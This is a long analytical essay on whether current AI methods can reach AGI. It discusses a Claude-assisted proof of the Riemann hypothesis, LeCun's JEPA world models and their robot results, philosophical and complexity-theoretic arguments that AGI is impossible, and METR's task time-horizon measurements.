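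The Lean check does not depend on trusting Alpöge, but he is the main source on how much of the work Claude did, so that is less certain. He is a number theorist who had been thinking about the problem since his student days, and he says he steered the work towards the right setting. Over about six weeks, Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. He announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and said that a cynical reading of the timing would be false.

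### Do proofs answer the objection?

The Riemann proof refutes the crude version of the objection, that models can only return close variants of solutions they have seen. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, said he didn't think any human was about to find this proof, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

The proof also combines known ideas. In the last century, mathematicians solved an analogous problem about objects called function fields. One argument for that result relies on a quantity called multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. According to Alpöge, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Claude replaced multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, an established technique for carrying information from one part of number theory to another.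 Good mathematicians also make discoveries by applying a technique where nobody had thought to use it, so calling this recombination no longer distinguishes models from people.

The Riemann proof is consistent with Chollet's more careful claim. Number theory meets both of his conditions, since it has an enormous literature and Lean can check its proofs. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that they expected AI to produce new science in fields with adequate knowledge coverage. In the same report, they wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough for "paradigm-shifting innovation" were firmly in the realm of science fiction. Whether the Riemann proof is innovation of that kind may depend on whether its methods help solve other problems, and mathematicians will need to understand the proof before they can judge that.

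The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make prior knowledge useless, and Astra still learned the games faster than most people who completed them. Even if Astra had practised on similar games, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that models reason well only about what they already know. But the games and the Lean proofs both provide reliable feedback, since Lean rejects a false proof and a game moves on to the next level when the player wins.

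The evidence is much thinner for tasks without feedback. Fiction is a useful example because training data contains so much of it, but no program can grade it. In the November roundup by thezvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel that they could not recite, and asking what came next. She says it is very hard to get them to write prose well, and that they do better when asked to predict the scene than to write it. Others in the roundup praise the writing of Google's Gemini Neon, so this is partly a matter of taste. If Piper is right, the models have learned the relevant patterns but use them badly, and training them on more novels would not obviously help.

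## Do they need perception, action and a model of the world?

Yann LeCun doubts that predicting text can teach a system how the world works. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model so that it can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Text seems a poor source for such a model, because it leaves out much of what people know from handling things, such as how hard to grip a paper cup.

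At a Paris conference in July, LeCun said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He usually calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, as much data as 29 trillion tokens of text. Patel's high estimate for everything an adult has sensed was only 100 billion tokens, so whether a child takes in more than a chatbot depends almost entirely on what counts as information. LeCun's own method discards much of what a camera records, which suggests that the raw count exaggerates what a child takes in.

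### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has also argued since 2023 that LLMs can't stay on track through a long answer. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is free of errors is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of error, a 1,000-token answer is error-free about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Longer reasoning has made models much better, but it should have made them worse if errors accumulated this way.

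The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads a question may get ten tokens wrong in a row and the rest right. If all errors came in runs of ten, the average error rate would still be 0.1%, but about 90% of 1,000-token answers would have no errors. The formula also assumes that every error is permanent. If a model repairs 95% of its independent errors, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.005%, and 61% of 10,000-token answers end up correct.

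If each line of the original 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nothing had caught the errors, the chance of a correct proof would have been about one in 24 million. Lean, a program that checks proofs, catches such errors, so Claude could replace the faulty steps.

LeCun's argument still has some force where a mistake can't be detected or undone. A robot that drops a glass, for example, can't undo the damage the way a language model can revise a sentence. But any system that builds predictions on its own earlier predictions has this problem, including the kind LeCun proposes.

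### How JEPA works

His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts embeddings instead of words or pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, such as part of an image. LeCun's company AMI Labs concedes in its launch statement, reprinted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), that generating the data itself has worked astonishingly well for language. It says the same approach works badly for cameras and other sensors because so much of what they record is unpredictable.

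For example, a film might show a ball rolling under a tree on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf, and if it can't, its best prediction may be a green blur. An embedding can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the ball.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that LeCun and other researchers at Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program cuts each clip into small patches and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the embeddings of the hidden patches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder encodes the full clip, and training reduces the difference between its embeddings and the predictions. Without this copy, the encoder could give every patch the same embedding,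 which would make the predictions perfect but leave the embeddings with no information about the video.

This teaches the system what tends to happen in videos, but not what its own actions would do. So the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by people. The new predictor takes the current embedding, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next embedding.

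To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then simulates hundreds of random movements and keeps those whose predicted embeddings are closest to the goal's. If the goal's embedding were (3, 1), a movement that led to (2, 1) would be at a distance of 1 and one that led to (0, 2) at a distance of 4, so the system would rank the first higher. The embedding of a real frame has about 360,000 numbers. The system samples new movements around the best ones, repeats this ten times, and makes the resulting movement. Then it takes another picture and plans again.

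### What the robots could do

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations. Octo had trained on over a million recorded robot sequences, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2's predictor.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
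| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at placing a box than at just grasping one. This may be due to the small sample or to the extra pictures it got for the longer task.

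The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. With Cosmos, planning each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and the robot never managed to pick up and place an object. This is good evidence that predicting embeddings is more practical than generating video for controlling a robot.

But the planning was very limited. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one movement ahead. For placing an object, people had to divide the task into steps by giving V-JEPA 2 two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked. They report that predictions further ahead are less accurate, as in LeCun's argument about LLMs. To reduce these errors, they train the predictor on its own predictions and take a new picture after every movement.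 Taking a new picture is a kind of self-correction.

V-JEPA 2 also learned less efficiently than a child. It trained on at least 60 times as many hours of video as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake.

### World models also improve with scale

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew, and they could extrapolate the curve well beyond the runs used to fit it. Models with lower error also planned more successfully. In a simulated kitchen, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could do tasks that required moving objects and planning several steps ahead. On a real robot arm, the smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying.

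LeCun's view therefore contradicts the claim that scaling is sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary. He disputes what laboratories should scale, and JEPA models seem to need scale as much as LLMs do. Like LLMs, V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are transformers.

The limit for robots may be data rather than compute. A training run of 10²² operations uses about 1/50,000 of the compute of the largest language-model training runs, but robot recordings are scarce and expensive. DoorDash now pays its delivery workers to film themselves folding laundry and washing dishes so it can sell the videos to robotics companies, according to Mint's *Bots in the real world*.

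Other companies are scaling up models that do generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer, trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes, that can produce up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent as the camera moves. The company says that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. But a model that keeps a scene consistent may still be unable to predict what happens when a robot pushes something, and physical accuracy is harder to judge by eye than consistency.

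Developers can also build robot control systems from language models. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence demonstrated π0.5, a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to control robots. Robots using it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. They made many mistakes, but the demonstration suggests that what a model learns from the internet can help it act.

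Many systems are still unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that a compact robot model succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on 20 simulated tasks under clean conditions and in 56.5% under randomized ones. When the researchers trained it on 50 tasks instead of those 20, its success rate under randomized conditions fell to 49.9%. Self-driving cars do much better, but they have had far more practice at one job. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has driven over 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation.

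### What AMI Labs has shown

When LeCun left Meta, he said he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, keep lasting memories, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions (Fortune, 2025). His company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

By August 2026, AMI Labs had published theoretical papers on JEPA but had not released a model that outsiders could use, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. LeCun hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch's forecaster, who admits to believing in LLMs, thought the most likely date for a first public release was around May 2028. In September, AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still in a research phase, and he would not announce products or dates (Cadena 3's *Las empresas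 de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*).

Such a short record is weak evidence either way. It matters more that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says world models complement LLMs rather than replace them. If he is right, a future AGI might use an LLM for language and a JEPA model to predict the physical world, and it would be hard to say which camp was right.

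### Do language models already have world models?

Researchers first tested this with board games. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to make legal moves almost every time. They then trained a second network to work out the position of the discs from the transformer's internal numbers, and it was right about nearly every square. When they altered those numbers as if a disc had changed color, the transformer chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built a model of the board and was using it to choose moves.

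Larger models can plan ahead in a similar way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A couplet is a very short plan, but the experiment shows that a system that outputs one token at a time can plan beyond the next token.

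A model can predict accurately without having found the rule behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets well. They then trained it to calculate the force on each planet. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and its answers for different samples of orbits implied different laws. Newton's law also works for rockets and tides, so a system that had found it could handle cases unlike its training data. But this transformer was small and had learned only from orbits, so the result may not apply to LLMs that have read physics textbooks.

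LeCun's own recent work suggests that language models learn part of the world's structure from text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) tested whether text and image models represent the same things as similar. For each of about a thousand captioned images, it compared the ten captions closest to the image's caption in a text model with the ten images closest to the image in an image model. About 15% matched for the language model Qwen2.5-72B and 18% for a JEPA model with 660 times fewer parameters, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

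That JEPA model also trained only on text, which counts against the view that text is the wrong material to learn from. But it had the advantage of learning from pairs of texts that described the same image. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) challenges the theory behind such results, but the measurements don't depend on the proof. Planning requires models that predict the results of actions, and neither the theory nor the measurements cover those.

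GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to planning. The games are far simpler than a kitchen, but the model won them in fewer moves than people usually needed, which it could hardly have done without some way to predict the effects of its actions.

### Does AGI need physical skill?

Most definitions of AGI don't require physical action. Being unable to lay a pipe disqualified the hypothetical office system under only one definition, which requires a system to do every task. Some philosophers think real understanding requires a body, but forecasts about paid work or test scores don't need to settle that question.

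But LeCun's claim goes beyond physical work. According to Transformer, supporters of world models hope these models will eventually simulate cause and effect in abstract matters too. A manager launching a product in a new country must divide the goal into steps, and each step into smaller ones, while predicting how customers and competitors will respond. If LLMs lack the model of cause and effect this requires, they should fail at long office projects as well as at plumbing.

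## Could current methods be incapable in principle?

LeCun thinks engineers can supply what LLMs lack. Other critics argue that AGI is out of reach no matter how much data and compute a lab has. Their arguments come from computer science, physics, logic and philosophy, and some would rule out far more than others.

### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove mathematically that machine learning cannot produce a humanlike mind in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and every learning method, present or future. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. Ingenia must use these examples to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves as people do in new situations.

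The standard for success is very low. Suppose 4 of 16 possible actions would be humanlike in a given situation, so choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time. The program only has to beat this by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complicated. If it takes n bits to describe a situation, a margin of 1/n is enough, so with 100 bits the program could pass by succeeding 26% of the time. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time. The researchers call this problem AI-by-Learning.

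They conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that the number of steps grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish any but small cases. A method that takes n³ steps for an n-bit input is tractable, since 100 bits require only a million steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the same input, which would take an H100 chip about 40 million years, and every extra bit would double the time. Formally, AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

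The proof relies on a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short program can get every label right or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

If Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance. They would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behavior, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh strings. If the best program beat a coin toss, a perfect program would exist, and otherwise none would. The argument therefore has three premises:

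1. Building humanlike AI from human data means solving AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
3. No method solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a mind. In a later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI.

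The best reply comes from Guerzhoy (2024), who points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D changes meaning between the first two premises. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the data can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of a cryptographic hash function, which programmers design to look random. A method that solved the problem would have to learn all such patterns. A humanlike AI would have to learn only how people behave, and human behavior is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. So if AI-by-Learning covers every pattern, the first premise is false, and if it covers only human behavior, nobody has proved the second.

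Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out learning tasks that computers can already learn. Every step still works if we replace human behavior with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even show that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

He considers whether someone could repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, so human data might include some patterns that no method can learn. For instance, someone can encrypt messages with a secret list of random numbers, and no amount of training on other data would let a model predict the result. However, employers don't need a machine that can predict it. A repaired proof would have to define human behavior exactly and show that the unlearnable parts matter. Every learning method also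 favors some patterns over others, so the proof would have to address the possibility that a method's biases happen to suit human behavior. Children offer some support for this possibility, because they learn to behave like the people around them in under twenty years. If their brains are computers, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, at least one kind of computer starts with suitable biases.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related result about how to define AGI. If a critic can choose the mix of tasks, a system's worst possible average equals its score on its worst task, because the critic can choose a mix that contains nothing else. A system that scores 95% on 99 tasks and zero on the hundredth averages 94% if they all count equally, and zero if only the last one counts. People would fail by this worst-case standard too. Anyone who claims that AGI exists, or that it can't exist,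 has to say which tasks count and how much each one counts.

Language models also seem to have met the theorem's low standard for at least one human behavior, writing. A program that guessed at random from 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4, while the corrected scaling law gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97. This can't refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow without limit, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in simple cases. But language models usually predict text better when given more preceding text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complexity makes them fail.

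The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, but it leaves open whether a fast method can learn the patterns in human behavior. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behavior only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
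2. Human intelligence is the behavior of a complex system, a living organism in a changing environment.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, whether by hand or by machine learning.

They base the third premise on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. As an example of a non-ergodic process, they use a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, depending on a fair coin flip. These average 1.05, so if a great many players each start with $100, their average after 100 rounds is about $13,000. But a typical player, who wins 50 rounds and loses 50, ends up with 52 cents. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

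Machine learning has a similar problem, according to Landgrebe and Smith. A developer uses a model's errors on past data to estimate its future errors, which works only if past and future data come from the same distribution. In a changing world they don't, so a model that tests well may still fail on new data.

There is no guarantee, but a model can still succeed if it has learned something that stays the same while other things change. Nobody can predict what a particular player of Peters's game will win, but the rule of the game takes one line, and we used it to calculate the results above. Landgrebe and Smith say this example is too simple to support conclusions about real complex systems. They may be right, but then being non-ergodic doesn't by itself make a system impossible to model, and they need another reason to think intelligence is impossible to model.

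They are more convincing when they answer two common arguments for AGI. One is based on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They answer that the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right network, or that intelligent behavior is a fixed function. The other argument is that the brain is a physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They answer that nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain to start the simulation.

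The philosopher David Chalmers offered a better argument in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or modeling anything, so engineers may be able to produce intelligence too. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic events with no preparation, so a physical mechanism can do this without first modeling its whole environment. Their weakest premise is therefore that a computer needs an adequate model of the human organism. AGI has to do what people do, but it needn't copy them, just as an airplane can fly without being a good model of a pigeon.

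Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks don't show AGI is impossible, but they predict that fair tests will show models can't cope with sequences missing from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis count against that prediction.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI from the 1960s on, when researchers were mostly trying to program intelligence as explicit rules. He argued that people rely on skills they can't put into words, such as knowing how close to stand to a stranger. His argument has these premises:

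1. General intelligence depends on tacit know-how.
2. Only a being with a body, a childhood and a place in a culture can acquire this know-how.
3. Computers have none of these.

Dreyfus also originally assumed that a computer could use only what its programmers could spell out. That assumption proved false, because neural networks learn to recognize faces from examples even though nobody can state the rules. Ragnar Fjelland, in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), argued that the rest of Dreyfus's case still holds. He wrote that computers are not in the world, and that finding correlations in large amounts of data doesn't teach a system what causes what. People learn about causes largely by doing things and seeing what happens.

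The sociologist Harry Collins had already challenged the premise about bodies in a 1996 review of Dreyfus's work. He discussed the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was blind from birth and had never used her hands. She had learned about the world from books read to her, and she spoke about it intelligently. Collins concluded that a person can acquire a culture's know-how through language with very little use of a body. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a human body, with a front and a back, and could be moved around. Collins later tested the idea on himself by answering questions about gravitational-wave physics, a field he had studied for years as a sociologist but never practiced. Most of the physicists who judged the answers couldn't tell his from a fellow physicist's.

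Talking about physics is not the same as building a detector, and some know-how probably requires practice. But that doesn't show that AI systems can't have practice, and it is a reason to give it to them. Fjelland's point about causes is stronger against pretraining alone than against reinforcement learning, where a system learns from its own actions. Robots already have bodies of a kind, so a defender of the argument would have to show that a machine can't have anything close enough to a childhood or a culture.

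### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued from mathematical logic that the mind is not a computer. They relied on a theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. For any such system F that is strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence." If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true. Lucas and Penrose reasoned as follows:

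1. If a mathematician's mind were a computer, some formal system F would contain everything she could prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.

She could then prove something that F can't, so her mind would not be a computer after all.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the mistake in 1960. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and she would have little hope of checking this for a system complicated enough to describe her mind. Good mathematicians have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

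C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. We wouldn't conclude that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else.

Alan Turing noted in 1947 that such theorems apply only to machines that never make mistakes, and both people and language models make them. The theorem also has little to do with the work that most definitions of AGI cover. If Lean is consistent, it has an unprovable sentence of its own, but Alpöge and Claude still used it to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

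### The octopus and the Chinese room

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tell a story about two people who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen land, taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking, and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. The argument behind the story is this:

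1. The meaning of words lies in their connection to something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to convey.
2. Language models learn only from the form of language, which is to say from sequences of words.
3. Nobody can work out the connection from the form alone.

This argument concludes that a language model cannot learn what words mean. Its second premise is now the easiest to reject, because many models also train on images and on the results of running code. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone.

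The third premise is also doubtful. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and text contains much information about those relations. Guerzhoy takes the history of physics as evidence that a learner with suitable biases could learn to predict physical processes. Astronomers worked out what stars are made of without visiting one, though they could study starlight.

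Bender and Koller's story makes two claims at once, that the octopus doesn't understand its messages and that it can't help with the bear. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, helps to separate them. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. By following an English rulebook that tells him which characters to send back, he gives such good answers that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle's premises are short:

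1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to understand them.

So running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics usually reject the second premise, arguing that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not understand a word.

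Whether or not the room understands Chinese, Searle assumes its answers are perfect. His argument therefore can't show that a computer will fail at any task, and it doesn't affect a definition of AGI based on what a system can do. Understanding may still matter for other questions, such as whether a machine has a mind.

The bear example, by contrast, tests performance, and researchers can repeat it. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and its replies were useless. Current models have trained on survival guides and veterinary textbooks as well as small talk, and they can give sensible advice about bears. If a lack of understanding makes them fail in stranger situations, those failures will show up in tests, and researchers can count them without agreeing on what understanding is.

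### A list of 23 requirements

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, doesn't look for one missing ingredient but lists 23 things that general intelligence needs. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and keeps a requirement only if at least two traditions of research support it. The list includes causal reasoning, embodiment, emotion, cultural transmission and the ability to model other people's incentives. In outline, the argument is:

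1. General intelligence has many requirements, which belong to different levels of description, such as the computational, the biological and the institutional.
2. Nobody can reduce these requirements to one another.
3. Progress on one requirement is therefore not progress on the others.

Bakshi concludes that neither scaling nor any single new architecture can produce AGI, but the third step of the argument doesn't follow from the second. A child's height can't be reduced to her weight, yet food increases both. Training on text has likewise improved translation, arithmetic and programming at the same time, although none of these is a form of another.

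It is also hard to show that each item is necessary. Humans are the only general intelligence we can study. Bakshi admits this and tries to exclude features that people merely happen to have, but some seem to remain on the list. One item contrasts a persistent entity with a system that can be copied and reset, but being easy to copy doesn't stop a system from learning a new skill. Another requires planning over several decades, which many people never do.

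The oldest item is symbol grounding, the requirement that symbols connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Bakshi cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compares a text-only model to someone with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Harnad argues that adding images only turns it into a Chinese–image dictionary, because the model still handles the images as statistics. This is again an argument about meaning, and we can't use it to predict which tasks such a model will fail.

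Bakshi examines only six of the requirements in depth and describes the other seventeen as candidates. The paper's best feature is its five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it. Few philosophical critics have offered that much. The list of requirements is therefore more useful as a guide to what researchers should test than as a proof that current methods will fail.

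### Limits on LLMs and limits on computers

These arguments would have very different consequences if they were sound.

| Argument | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| The octopus | Understanding in models trained only on text |
| Dreyfus and Fjelland | General intelligence in computers without a body and an upbringing |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Building humanlike AI from human data in a realistic time |
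| Landgrebe and Smith | General intelligence in any computer |
| Lucas and Penrose | A computer that equals human mathematicians |
| The Chinese room | Understanding that comes only from running a program |

When one kind of model has a limit, engineers can change the model, sometimes very easily. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown, under standard assumptions, that a transformer's fixed number of layers prevents it from solving some problems that require many steps in a row if it has to answer at once. They also showed that the limit disappears if the transformer can write out enough intermediate steps, as reasoning models do. An argument that pretrained models can't reason because of their fixed depth would have been sound in 2020, but little of it would apply to the systems of 2026.

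A limit on all computers would be far more serious, and some such limits exist. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, so Turing's proof gives us no reason to think that computers can't match people. To prove AGI impossible on any computer, a critic would have to name something that people can do and prove that no computer can do it.

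## How much human work can AI now do unaided, including AI research?

The case that AGI is near depends heavily on how much work AI systems already do without help, and how fast that is growing. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

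### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people need one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

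success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.81, which gives the success rate for other task lengths on the curve.

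| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

An employer who can accept failure half the time could therefore give GPT-5 tasks five times as long as an employer who needs 80% success could. For 99% success, the curve would limit tasks to about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

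Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. The horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

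METR's human testers were new to the projects they worked on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner. A system with an eight-hour horizon might therefore save an experienced employee much less than eight hours.

### Why METR can no longer measure the best models

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons:

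| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here because METR has since changed its set of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set in January, and most results fell within the old margins of error.

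According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, doubling every seven or eight months. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. Other estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours and horizons kept doubling every four months, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, by mid-2028. If they doubled every seven months, they would get there by mid-2030.

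But METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein told people who took the estimate too literally that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The four-month trend would reach a working year in the autumn of 2027 if the true figure was 66 hours, or around the end of 2028 if it was 5 hours.

The interval is so wide because METR has too few tasks that the model cannot do. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, researchers need plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that only 19 of the software tasks were estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The human times for many of the longest tasks are also guesses. When METR added a stronger model,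 Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

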